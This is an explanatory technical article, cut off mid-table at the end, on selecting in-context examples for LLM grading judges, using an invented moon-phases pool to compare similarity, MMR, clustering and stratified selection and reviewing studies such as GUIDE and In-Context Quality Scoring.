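Suppose a teacher has eleven graded explanations of the moon's phases and wants to show a judge three of them as examples when it grades a new one. Most selection methods first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but with only two, we can draw each answer as an arrow on a page and describe it by its direction.

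| Answer | Main subject | Direction | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sunlight | 0° | 5 |
| B | Sunlight | 8° | 5 |
| C | Sunlight | 14° | 2 |
| D | The moon's orbit | 38° | 5 |
| E | The moon's orbit | 44° | 5 |
| F | The moon's orbit | 47° | 4 |
| G | The moon's orbit | 56° | 3 |
| H | The view from Earth | 77° | 2 |
| I | The view from Earth | 80° | 5 |
| J | The view from Earth | 85° | 5 |
| K | The view from Earth | 90° | 5 |

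The new answer is about the orbit and points to 42°. Eight of the eleven graded answers scored 4 or 5, as might happen in a good class.

Random selection gives every set of three answers the same chance. Of the 165 possible sets, 56 (about a third) contain only 4s and 5s. Stratified selection avoids such sets by splitting the pool into grade bands, such as 1–2, 3 and 4–5, and drawing one answer at random from each. In this pool, it always picks G, the only answer in the lowest band, along with either C or H and one of the eight strong answers.

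Nearest-neighbour selection picks the answers most similar to the new one. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. E is 2° from the new answer, so their similarity is 0.999, and D and F come next. Their grades are 5, 5 and 4.

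Nearest neighbours often resemble one another too, which wastes space in the prompt. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) penalises this repetition. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, first narrowed the pool to the most similar texts, keeping three times as many as they needed. MMR then picks examples one at a time, always taking the candidate $u$ with the highest value of

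$$\alpha\,\text{sim}(x,u) - (1-\alpha)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(u,s)$$

where $x$ is the text being judged, $S$ is the set of examples picked so far, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much similarity to $x$ counts against variety.

With the six answers closest to the new one (B to G) as candidates and $\alpha$ set to 0.5, MMR picks E first, based only on similarity to the new answer because no examples have been chosen yet. B then scores 0.5(0.829) − 0.5(0.809) = 0.010, while D scores only 0.0015 because it is so close to E. MMR therefore picks B second, and D third. The three answers cover two subjects, but all have a 5.

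Spread-out selection does not use the new answer and chooses examples that are as far apart from each other as possible. For three examples, maximising the smallest gap between any two gives A, E and K, which all have a 5.

K-means clustering starts with three provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The answer closest to each centre becomes an example. Clustering this pool by its text gives clusters that match the three subjects, and the examples are B, F and J, with grades of 5, 4 and 5.

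The same algorithm can cluster the grades instead. The best three clusters are then the two 2s, the 3 and the 4 together, and the seven 5s.

| Method | Answers chosen | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified by grade | C or H; G; one strong answer | 2; 3; 4 or 5 |
| Nearest neighbours | D, E, F | 5, 5, 4 |
| MMR | B, D, E | 5, 5, 5 |
| Spread-out | A, E, K | 5, 5, 5 |
| K-means on text | B, F, J | 5, 4, 5 |
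| K-means on grades | C or H; F or G; any 5 | 2; 3 or 4; 5 |

The invented directions make this result unusually clear-cut, but any pool with few weak answers carries the same risk. Three of the four text-based methods aim for diversity, but the examples they pick vary in subject matter, not in quality. Clustering on grades has the opposite weakness, because it might pick three answers that make the same point. It also doesn't guarantee an example of every grade, since a rare grade can be grouped with its neighbours, as the 3 is here.

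Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024) describe an in-context prediction as depending essentially on a local set of similar instances and their labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the most common label among the items closest to it. If an LLM judge does something similar, it will tend to grade a weak answer too highly when the retrieved examples are strong answers on the same subject.

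### Examples on either side of a grade boundary

*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Its method, GUIDE, looks for pairs of responses with similar content but different grades. F and G are such a pair in the moon pool. They are only 9° apart, but F has a 4 and G a 3, so together they show why an answer about the orbit loses one point.

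The tests of GUIDE used three collections of graded responses. In the physics collection, 314 high-school students answered one question, and human graders marked whether each response met each of 11 criteria. The chemistry collection had four grading tasks with 163 to 184 responses each, and the teacher-education collection had four with 229 to 236, all graded 0, 1 or 2. Three-fifths of each collection supplied the examples, one-fifth was used for validation and one-fifth for the final test. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

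GUIDE selects its boundary cases from a pool of real student responses, each paired with its human grade and a rationale for that grade. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the rationales. For a response graded 1, for instance, it had to explain why the grade was not 0 and what the response lacked for a 2.

In each of the search's five rounds, GUIDE tests 32 sets of 4 to 16 examples on the validation responses. It begins with random sets, then uses the results to predict which untested sets would do well. It creates some of the new candidates by finding a response similar to a member of the best set so far but one grade higher or lower, then either adding it to the set or replacing that member with it. After each round except the last, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the rationales based on the best set. GUIDE uses the same final set for every test response.

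The table gives the average share of test responses that got exactly the human grade.

| Selection method | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, no selection | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Random | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78% | 58% | 52% |
| Vote-k (spread-out) | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| BRIDGE | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| GUIDE | 92% | 80% | 71% |

Nearest neighbours was the best of the simple methods in physics and the worst in teacher education, where it scored 7 points below the fixed set. Vote-k, which Chu and colleagues describe as a spread-out method like the one above, always scored close to random selection. In chemistry, the fixed set beat all three simple methods by at least 7 points. It had three expert examples per task, possibly one for each grade, although the paper doesn't specify this. Its advantage could also come from its expert-written rationales.

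BRIDGE, GUIDE's strongest competitor in the table, also tries many example sets on the validation responses but doesn't look for boundary pairs. It scored 7 to 16 points higher than the fixed set, and GUIDE added another 2 to 5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from searching for example sets and checking them against human grades, and a smaller part from what is specific to GUIDE.

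Even that smaller part has two possible causes, because GUIDE's rationales also differ from BRIDGE's. Chu and colleagues refer to ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, but report no figures from them. GUIDE chooses its final set by validation accuracy and uses boundary pairs only to break ties, so the chosen set may contain few boundary pairs.

The test sets were also small. The four chemistry tasks had about 140 test responses in total, so GUIDE's 4-point lead over BRIDGE is about six responses. In physics, BRIDGE's published accuracy is 0.90 and its error rate is 0.19, but on a yes/no scale the two must add up to 1. If the error rate is correct, GUIDE's lead is 11 points instead of 2.

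The types of error do fit the idea behind GUIDE. With the fixed set, the judge was off by one grade on 31% of the chemistry responses and 37% of the teacher-education ones. GUIDE cut these shares to 20% and 28%. The judge was almost never off by two grades with the fixed set, so one-grade errors were nearly the only ones that better examples could fix.

Chu and colleagues found that text similarity and text diversity are unreliable ways to choose examples for grading. They did not test stratified selection, so their results don't show whether one random example of each grade would have worked as well as a boundary pair.

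### When similar essays worked better

In an earlier study, *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 three scored essays as examples. They compared choosing the examples at random from various quality levels with choosing the three essays most similar to the one being scored. They report that the similar essays were consistently better, but give no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

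They do compare using similar essays as examples with using no examples, with the marking guide in both prompts. On a large collection of American school essays, the similar essays raised the average QWK over eight essay questions from 0.34 to 0.47, although QWK fell on one of the questions, from 0.37 to 0.33. On English essays by Chinese high-school students, QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

This conflicts with the interview scores, where retrieved responses did worse than a fixed balanced set. Differences between the example pools may explain part of this. Most of the interview ratings were high, while the Chinese students' essays averaged 10.7 out of 20, so examples retrieved from the essays are much more likely to have low or middling scores.

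Similar essays may also be more likely to deserve similar scores. A short essay by a struggling learner of English probably resembles other short essays with simple vocabulary, which also tend to have low scores. The scores of the retrieved examples then nearly give the judge the answer. In the interviews, content was a poorer guide to quality, so the neighbours' scores would have been less informative. Anyone with a graded pool can check this without an LLM judge by measuring how well the scores of each text's nearest neighbours predict its own.

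### Examples for the same search query

To evaluate search engines, researchers increasingly use LLM judges instead of people to decide whether each document is relevant to a query. An example for the same query shows the judge what the user was looking for, while one for another query mainly shows how to do the task.

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) describes an earlier study in which McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald compared seven selection strategies on a single small Llama model. They concluded that it is best to use many examples from the same query.

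Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, then tested which same-query examples work best. People judged the documents that search systems had ranked highest, and Llama 3.1 8B judged the rest, using some of the human-judged documents as examples. The researchers chose examples from documents with any label, only relevant documents or only non-relevant ones. The table shows F1, which combines precision (the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the judge found). DL-19 and DL-20 contain short passages, while TREC-8 contains long documents.

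| Examples in the prompt | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.663 | 0.515 |
| Three, any label | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| Three relevant | 0.875 | 0.849 | 0.732 |
| All judged documents | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.747 |
| All relevant ones | 0.874 | 0.847 | 0.654 |
| All non-relevant ones | 0.814 | 0.782 | 0.785 |

With one, two or three examples, using only relevant documents beat a random selection on all three collections. This favours one-sided sets, since a set of only relevant documents is the closest equivalent in this task to a set of only strong examples.

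The result reversed when the prompt included every judged document. Using both relevant and non-relevant documents was then better than using only relevant ones on all three collections, with a 9-point difference on TREC-8. On that collection, non-relevant documents alone did best. The last three rows come from a separate experiment whose scores without examples were up to 2.4 points higher, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little.

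A likely reason is that a relevant document contains what the user wanted to know and so works partly as a reference answer, while a non-relevant document shows only one of many ways to be irrelevant. Relevant examples are therefore more informative when there is room for only a few. Once the judge has seen plenty of them, another adds little, and documents that look relevant but aren't can show what separates relevant documents from non-relevant ones.

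F1 doesn't count correctly rejected documents, so it can be higher with examples that push a judge toward "relevant". That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the judge's labels also led to more accurate conclusions about which search systems differed significantly, with a correlation of 0.924 on DL-19 for three relevant examples against 0.889 for three examples with any label.

Otero and Parapar also had a model read the judged documents and write a description of what counts as relevant for the query. On TREC-8, a description based on the relevant documents gave an F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.654 for the documents themselves. On DL-20, however, the documents did better than the description. For long texts, a written criterion may therefore work better than showing the graded work in full, which is consistent with Lail's finding on one-sentence criteria.

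### One-sided examples that correct a habit

Saha and colleagues ran a different test of one-sided sets. They asked models to copy the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, with six examples from other queries in the prompt. The models often copied far too much. The team then gave the articles on which two models had done worst to a third, GPT-4o-mini, with new sets of examples.

Only a small share of each example article was relevant in one set, a large share was relevant in another, and a third, balanced set covered the range. On the 2009 collection, precision, the share of the copied text that was relevant, was 0.342 with the small-share set, 0.226 with the balanced set and 0.162 with the large-share set. On the 2010 collection, it was 0.285, 0.227 and 0.126, respectively. The best of the team's original example sets had 0.252 on the 2009 collection and 0.224 on the 2010 collection, so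 the balanced set was worse on the 2009 collection and about equal on the 2010 one.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the examples with small shares teach the model to find a little relevant text among a lot of irrelevant text, but they may simply teach it to copy less. The test used articles from which other models had copied the wrong text, and the results cover only precision, which can rise even if the model misses more of the relevant text. Under either explanation, the best set of examples was the one that countered the usual mistake, much as weak examples seemed to help a judge that scored interviews generously.

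### Clustering stories by their scores

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is a rare case of choosing a judge's examples by clustering on scores. LLM judges rated short stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. The examples came from a fifth of a collection of 97 human-rated stories. To choose them, the researchers treated each story's five scores as a list of numbers, ran k-means on the lists and picked representative stories.

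This can separate two stories with the same average, such as a moving story with a simple plot and a clever one that doesn't move readers. It ignores what the stories are about.

But the study didn't compare this way of selecting examples with any other. It compared models, prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and sets of 5, 7 and 10 examples. The best single judge, Llama 3.1 70B with seven examples, had an average rank correlation of 0.606 with the human ratings. An earlier study had reported about 0.51 for GPT-4o without examples, but it used a different model as well as a different prompt. With only about 19 stories to choose from, any method that picked ten would have chosen many of the same ones.

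A team of these judges, one for each quality, later compared stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. The team picked the reasoning models' stories in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. No evidence links this bias to the examples, but the result shows that choosing examples to represent the human scores doesn't guarantee good judgments on new stories.

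### Why no method wins everywhere

The evidence on similarity and diversity is just as mixed outside grading. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, using GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each of three datasets. To test diversity, they drew four new random examples for each of three runs and took a majority vote.

| Dataset | Similar examples | Random examples with voting |
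|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 76% | 79% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 85% | 84% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 90% | 88% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the best approach depends on the task. They may well be right, but differences of one to three questions in a hundred are weak evidence for it. In a more informative individual case, GPT-3.5 was asked where dusting would be hardest and shown similar examples, all about dust. It answered "most buildings", which was an option in the new question and also the answer to the last example. The close match made the answer easy to copy, and a judge shown similar scored examples could copy a grade in the same way.

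Kapuriya and colleagues ran a larger comparison on four classification tasks, with three small models and two measures of similarity. MMR did better than plain similarity in 15 of 24 cases, equally well in two and worse in seven. Where it helped, it usually worked best with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above and at least seven examples. However, none of the tasks involved grading, and a typical grading prompt has room for fewer than seven examples.

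Three differences between the studies probably explain much of the disagreement. First, they drew examples from different pools, and choosing by similarity is riskier when most of the graded work in the pool is strong. Second, their criteria depend on the topic to different degrees. What makes a document relevant to one query may be useless for the next, so examples for the same query help a lot, whereas a marking guide for essays may apply to many topics. Third, all the examples in the grading study already answered the same question as the new response, so there was less to gain from choosing even more similar ones.

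The strength of the model may also matter, but the evidence doesn't show how. The direct comparisons of selection methods used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 8 billion parameters, apart from a larger Llama in the interview study. In Omar and colleagues' test of newer models, adding random examples made little difference on average, so careful selection may have less to improve. But GPT-5.4's accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits still varied widely with the choice of examples.

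### Similar examples from every grade level

Searching separately within each grade band can give the judge examples that are similar to the new answer and also vary in grade. In the moon pool, the closest weak answer to the new one is C, which is 28° away, compared with 35° for H. The closest strong answer is E, and G is the only answer with a grade of 3. The prompt would then contain C (grade 2), G (grade 3) and E (grade 5).

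Several results make this plausible. GUIDE's pairs combine similar content with different grades, and GUIDE had the highest accuracy on all three collections. In translation, examples with a range of ratings worked better when they were for the same sentence. The interview study tested the closest variant, which used fixed examples at two levels and retrieved a similar response for the third. This did better than retrieval alone but worse than three fixed examples. None of these experiments retrieved the closest text at every level and compared the result with a fixed mixed set.

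The method could also mislead the judge. The strong example, E, has a similarity of 0.999 to the new answer, while the weak one, C, has only 0.883. A judge that relies on the closest example will lean toward E's score of 5, however good the new answer is. Since most examples in a skewed pool are strong, the closest strong example will usually match the new answer better than the closest weak one. Replacing E with B would make the strong example about as distant as the weak one, but B would be less useful for judging an explanation of the orbit.

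A small pool also limits the method. If only one answer in the pool is graded 3, every pupil's work gets that answer, G, as its middle example, whatever the work is about. With a larger pool, each pupil's work gets a different set of examples, so two equally good answers may get different grades. A fixed set of boundary pairs avoids this, but it matches some pupils' answers much better than others.

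## Scoring an answer by the mix of good and bad examples that best predicts it

All the selection methods above produce a set of examples that a judge uses to grade answers. *In-Context Quality Scoring* (Si, Sridhar and Lee) instead builds several sets with different shares of good and bad answers. It doesn't ask the model for a grade, but measures the probability the model assigns to the answer being judged after each set. The answer's score is the share of good examples in the set that makes the answer most probable.

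The manuscript is undated but cites work from December 2024. It is marked as under review for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and seems to have no published version. Its experiments are small and its models are old. The idea is still worth understanding because the method needs bad examples to measure anything, so it can't work with only top examples.

### The method step by step

In-Context Quality Scoring (ICQS) starts with a pool of good answers and a pool of bad ones, each paired with its question. In the sentiment tests, an example is a sentence from the financial news followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative", and the label is wrong in the bad examples. The examples have no grades, so the prompt contains no score to copy, unlike the prompt that made PaLM-2 repeat the number 79.

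The method uses evenly spaced ratios $r_j = j/M$, where $j$ runs from 0 to $M$. For each ratio, it draws $N$ examples, taking each one from the good pool with probability $r_j$ and otherwise from the bad pool. It puts them in the prompt, followed by the question $x$, and computes

$$\ell_j = \log P_j(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer being judged and $P_j$ is the model's probability after the $j$-th set. The model writes nothing. It only assigns a probability to each word of an existing answer, and $\ell_j$ is the sum of their logarithms. The ratio with the highest $\ell_j$ becomes the score.

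Suppose ICQS scores three pupils' explanations of the moon's phases. It uses sets of four examples from other science questions, with five ratios of good to bad examples. The log-likelihoods below are invented. Values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

| Good examples in the set | Right answer | Half-right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | −46 | −41 | −30 |
| 1 of 4 | −43 | −37 | −31 |
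| 2 of 4 | −40 | −35 | −34 |
| 3 of 4 | −37 | −36 | −38 |
| 4 of 4 | −35 | −39 | −43 |

The right answer is most probable after four good examples and scores 1. The half-right answer scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0. The wrong answer has the highest value in the table, perhaps because it is short, but this doesn't raise its score because ICQS doesn't compare one answer's values with another's.

### Minimum or maximum

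The manuscript gives two conflicting definitions of the score. In its first algorithm listing, $r$ is the share of bad examples, and the score is the ratio with the lowest log-likelihood. In the main text, $r$ is the share of good examples, and the score is the ratio with the highest log-likelihood. The appendix is consistent with the main text, because correct answers there are most probable at $r = 1$ and therefore score 1.

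Only the main text's version makes sense. The two reversals in the listing cancel out for clearly good and clearly bad answers, which could make the mistake hard to notice. The right answer in the table is least probable after four bad examples, which the listing labels $r = 1$, so it still scores 1. But the half-right answer is also least probable there, so it would score 1 too. The listing's comment also suggests a slip, because it describes this step as finding the most likely model.

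### What kind of source the examples suggest

The method rests on a theory of in-context learning by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A language model learns from documents that each have some consistent hidden property, which they call a concept. To predict the next word well, it has to work out the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, because the earlier lines suggest a text that pairs names with nationalities. Formally,

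$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept})$$

so the prediction averages over possible concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. More examples concentrate the weight on fewer concepts.

In ICQS, the concept is the quality of the source, so after a run of wrong answers the model should predict another wrong answer. Si and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to infer the ratio of good to bad examples from the answer. If all ratios are equally likely beforehand, the ratio that makes the answer most probable is also the most probable ratio given the answer. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) describes an earlier "channel" method with a similar reversal, which estimates the probability of a text given its label instead of the label given the text.

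Taking only the best ratio ignores how probable the others are. With equal starting probabilities, the half-right answer in the table makes the probability of a 0.5 ratio 66%, of 0.75 24%, and of 0.25 9%. The weighted mean of all five ratios is 0.54, which is a finer score and takes no extra computation. Si and colleagues chose a single ratio for simplicity, citing evidence that models tend to settle on one hypothesis. But the paper they cite, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), also observed smooth changes and modeled a compromise between selecting one hypothesis and averaging over several.

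The theory also suggests how a set of only top-graded examples affects an ordinary judge prompt, where the model has to predict a grade and so imitates a marker. Suppose two markers are equally likely at first, a generous one who gives 80% of work a 5 and a strict one who gives 20% of work a 5. If the model ignores the quality of the examples, three 5s make the generous marker 4³ = 64 times as likely as the strict one, while one 5 and two lower grades make the strict marker four times as likely as the generous one. Majority-label bias would then be a reasonable inference from the grades. If the model takes into account that the three texts are excellent, it has less reason to favour the generous marker, because a strict marker would also give them 5s. But three excellent texts reveal little about how strict the marker is with ordinary work, and a mixed set would reveal more.

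### How well the theory fits

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on coin flips, where the correct Bayesian prediction is known. All the models initially expected heads too often. Telling the models that lacked instruction tuning how biased the coin was barely changed their predictions, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing a series of flips worked much better, with a clear improvement after only three, although even 100 didn't remove the error completely. The models also gave recent flips more weight. The advantage of showing flips over stating the bias is encouraging for ICQS, which conveys proportions through examples instead of describing them.

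Language models are sensitive to the order of independent examples, which a strictly Bayesian model would ignore. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, that predictions shouldn't drift, on average, when a model adds data it generated itself. They found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and rejected the theory that in-context learning is Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept those violations but argue that their effect can be small. After 256 zeros and ones, the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were within 0.02 bits of the Bayesian ones, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The theory is therefore a fair approximation in simple cases, but judging essays is much more complex.

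ICQS also works only if models react to wrong examples. Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels from 0% to 100% and found that most models' performance changed little. Even prompts with only wrong labels beat prompts with no examples. If every model behaved this way, an answer would be about equally probable under every set of examples, and ICQS couldn't identify the mix that best predicts it. But one of their models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% on classification, and *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that its losses from wrong labels tended to grow with the number of examples. In that experiment, each class always had the same wrong label within a prompt, so the model had a consistent pattern to follow. Flipped sentiment labels are just as consistent, but bad essays can fail in many different ways, so they may not give the model such a pattern.

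### The problem of the middling answer

The half-right answer in the worked example is harder to explain than it looks. Suppose the model treats a mixed set as the work of a source that gives good answers a share $r$ of the time and bad ones otherwise. The probability of the answer is then

$$r\,P_g(\hat{y}) + (1-r)\,P_b(\hat{y})$$

where $P_g$ and $P_b$ are its probabilities under the good and bad sources. This is a straight line in $r$, so unless it is flat, its highest point is at 0 or 1 and never in between. An answer can peak at 0.5 only if the mixed examples make the model expect mediocre answers instead of some good and some bad ones.

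Si and colleagues believe that mixing very good and very bad examples produces the levels of quality in between. Their mathematical argument shows only that, under strong assumptions, a prompt with more good examples leans further toward the good source. There is also a practical reason for doubt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B increasing numbers of examples of a persona, such as a narcissist's answers to yes/no questions. The model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then suddenly, then levelled off. If quality works the same way, several neighbouring ratios of good to bad examples may have nearly the same effect.

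The problem matters less when scores are averaged over many answers. If a chatbot answers 60% of questions well, and ICQS gives its good answers a 1 and its bad ones a 0, its average is a sensible 0.6. Si and colleagues also consider the method best suited to averages, though their reason is that individual scores are noisy.

### Averaging over several draws

If only one set of examples is drawn for each ratio, an answer's score may depend on which examples were drawn, a problem that also affected the yes/no judge. The averaged variant, ICQS-Epistemic, draws $L$ sets for each ratio, averages the log-likelihoods and picks the ratio with the highest average.

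Averaging log probabilities gives a lot of weight to draws that give low probabilities. If two draws give log probabilities of −30 and −40, their average is −35, whereas averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives about −30.7. Chlon and colleagues proved that averaging probabilities over different orders of the same examples predicts at least as well, on average, as using one random order. Si and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of average.

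The listing for this variant has its own mistake. It picks the maximum but reuses the first listing's sampling step, where $r$ is the share of bad examples, so running it as written would give the best answers a score of 0.

### Results on sentiment

Si and colleagues used fewer than 60 good and bad examples for each task. They ran the sentiment tests on a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The table shows how often each method judged financial-news labels correctly. The prompted judge rated correctness from 1 to 5 without examples, while in ordinary few-shot prompting the model predicted the label itself.

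| Labels being judged | Prompted judge | Few-shot | ICQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | 48.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| "Neutral" for a positive or negative sentence | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 46.7% | 0% | 67.7% |

ICQS did no better than few-shot prompting on clearly right and wrong labels. It did better only on neutral cases, where few-shot prompting probably failed because its examples contained only positive and negative labels. Adding one neutral example might have fixed that, but the manuscript doesn't include that test. ICQS did much better overall than the prompted judge, but that judge was a weak 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and was given no examples.

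ICQS also handled synonyms. When the examples used "positive" and "negative" but the labels being judged were "happy" and "sad", correct labels still scored 1, so the method does more than count repeated words.

In another test, four small models labeled 30 financial sentences, and ICQS ranked the models in the same order as their true accuracy. A random ranking would match once in 24 tries. When Si and colleagues gave half credit for mistaking a positive sentence for a neutral one, two models swapped places in both the true ranking and the ICQS ranking. The change in the ICQS ranking is puzzling, because the answers were the same and ICQS doesn't use the true scores. Something else must have changed between the two tests, but Si and colleagues don't explain what.

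### Results on inference and jokes

The other two tasks used Llama 3 70B. One was natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ChaosNLI dataset records how people split on each case, and the aim was to recover those splits for 60 cases. For the other task, Si and colleagues took 480 human votes comparing jokes by 57 chatbots, kept 60 of the votes as examples and used the rest to rank the chatbots.

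| Method | Inference: mean error | Inference: Spearman | Jokes: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.333 | −0.12 | 0.305 |
| ICQS | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.486 |
| ICQS, averaged | 0.240 | 0.336 | 0.480 |

ICQS beat few-shot prompting on every measure, but the evidence is weak. The inference figures show each method's best result across different numbers of examples, which inflates them all. With 60 cases, a correlation of 0.245 is just short of statistical significance. Averaging over draws helped on inference but made no real difference on jokes.

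In the jokes test, each chatbot appeared in only about 15 of the 420 remaining votes, so the human ranking is unreliable. In that ranking, a late version of GPT-4 sits next to the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The approximate 95% intervals for the two jokes correlations also overlap widely (0.05 to 0.52 for few-shot prompting and 0.26 to 0.66 for ICQS). The prompt for this task lists the request, both jokes and then the winner, so the model seems to have been predicting a verdict instead of a joke. This makes the test closer to ordinary pairwise judging than to the method in the worked example.

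The manuscript reports no numbers for the prompted judge on either task, so the only published figures for its claim that ICQS consistently beats a prompted judge are those for Llama 2 7B on sentiment.

### Likelihood and quality

A text can be probable without being good. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that even prompted judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to a language model. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same bias in two tasks and reduced it by using the cases it affected most as examples.

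ICQS avoids the crudest form of this mistake, because common words and short sentences raise an answer's probability after every set of examples. Two later methods use similar comparisons, but neither varies the share of bad examples. *ContrastScore* (2025) scores text by the difference between the probabilities that two models assign to it. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) detects machine-written text by comparing its probability with and without an assistant-style context, which reduces the effect of fluency.

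Other differences between the good and bad examples can also affect the score. If the good explanations of the moon's phases are long and formal and the bad ones are short and chatty, a long, formal explanation that wrongly blames the Earth's shadow may be most probable after four good examples. A fair test would match the two pools in length and style so that they differ only in quality, but Si and colleagues report no such test.

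### What it costs to run

ICQS requires the probability of a text that someone else wrote. Open-weight models make this easy to get, but many commercial services return, at most, probabilities for words that their own model generates. ICQS also takes many calls, since using five ratios with ten draws each means reading every answer 50 times. Averaging only eight ordinary scores raised GPT-5.4's result on RewardBench 2 by about ten points, and nobody has compared the two approaches using equal compute.

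Five ratios also give only five possible scores, so ties are likely. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found this weakness in prompted judges that give whole-number scores to maths solutions. It also found that the model's confidence in a solution separated right from wrong better than those scores did. More ratios would give ICQS a finer scale, but each one adds calls, and a set of four examples can't have a ratio of exactly 0.6.

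## Testing and correcting the effect of an example set

Examples that help one judge can distort another's scores. The only reliable check is to test them with the judge that will use them, on the kind of text it will grade. This requires some texts graded by humans and a few thousand model calls.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to split the human-graded work into a pool to draw examples from and a test sample for the judge to score. No text should be in both, because a judge can repeat a grade it has seen in its prompt.

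The test sample should have the same mix of quality as the work the judge will grade. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate submissions to a machine-learning conference using a method based on pairwise comparisons. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.267 on 232 papers spread over the whole scale, but only 0.076 on all 11,513 submissions, whose scores cluster near the acceptance cutoff.

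Next, the judge scores the whole sample with no examples, a top-only set, a bottom-only set and a mixed set. All three sets have the same number of examples, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Each kind of set needs at least four draws, and each draw is rotated so that every example comes last once. With three examples per set, three kinds of set, four draws and three rotations make 36 prompts, plus the one without examples. Scoring 100 texts with all 37 prompts takes 3,700 calls.

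Running each prompt twice shows how many scores change when the prompt doesn't. If 18% of scores change between identical prompts, finding that 20% change between two example sets is weak evidence that the examples had an effect. Each repeat also has to be a new response from the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeated judgments were initially stored copies of earlier responses, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

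Repeated calls with the same examples can't replace testing different draws of examples, because a judge can be consistent and still depend heavily on its prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers using 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between repeated calls from 35% to 0.6%, but the measured effect of the wording grew nearly fivefold. In a smaller comparison, the order of the answers affected the judge's choice more when the prompt included examples than when the instructions were only reworded. A pairwise judge should therefore see each pair in both orders.

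### Eight invented essays

The numbers in this example are invented. Humans graded eight essays from 1 to 10. A judge scored the same essays once without examples and once with the first draw of each kind of example set.

| Scores | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |
| No examples | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
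| Top-only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Bottom-only | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |

The main measures are then:

| Measure | No examples | Top-only | Bottom-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
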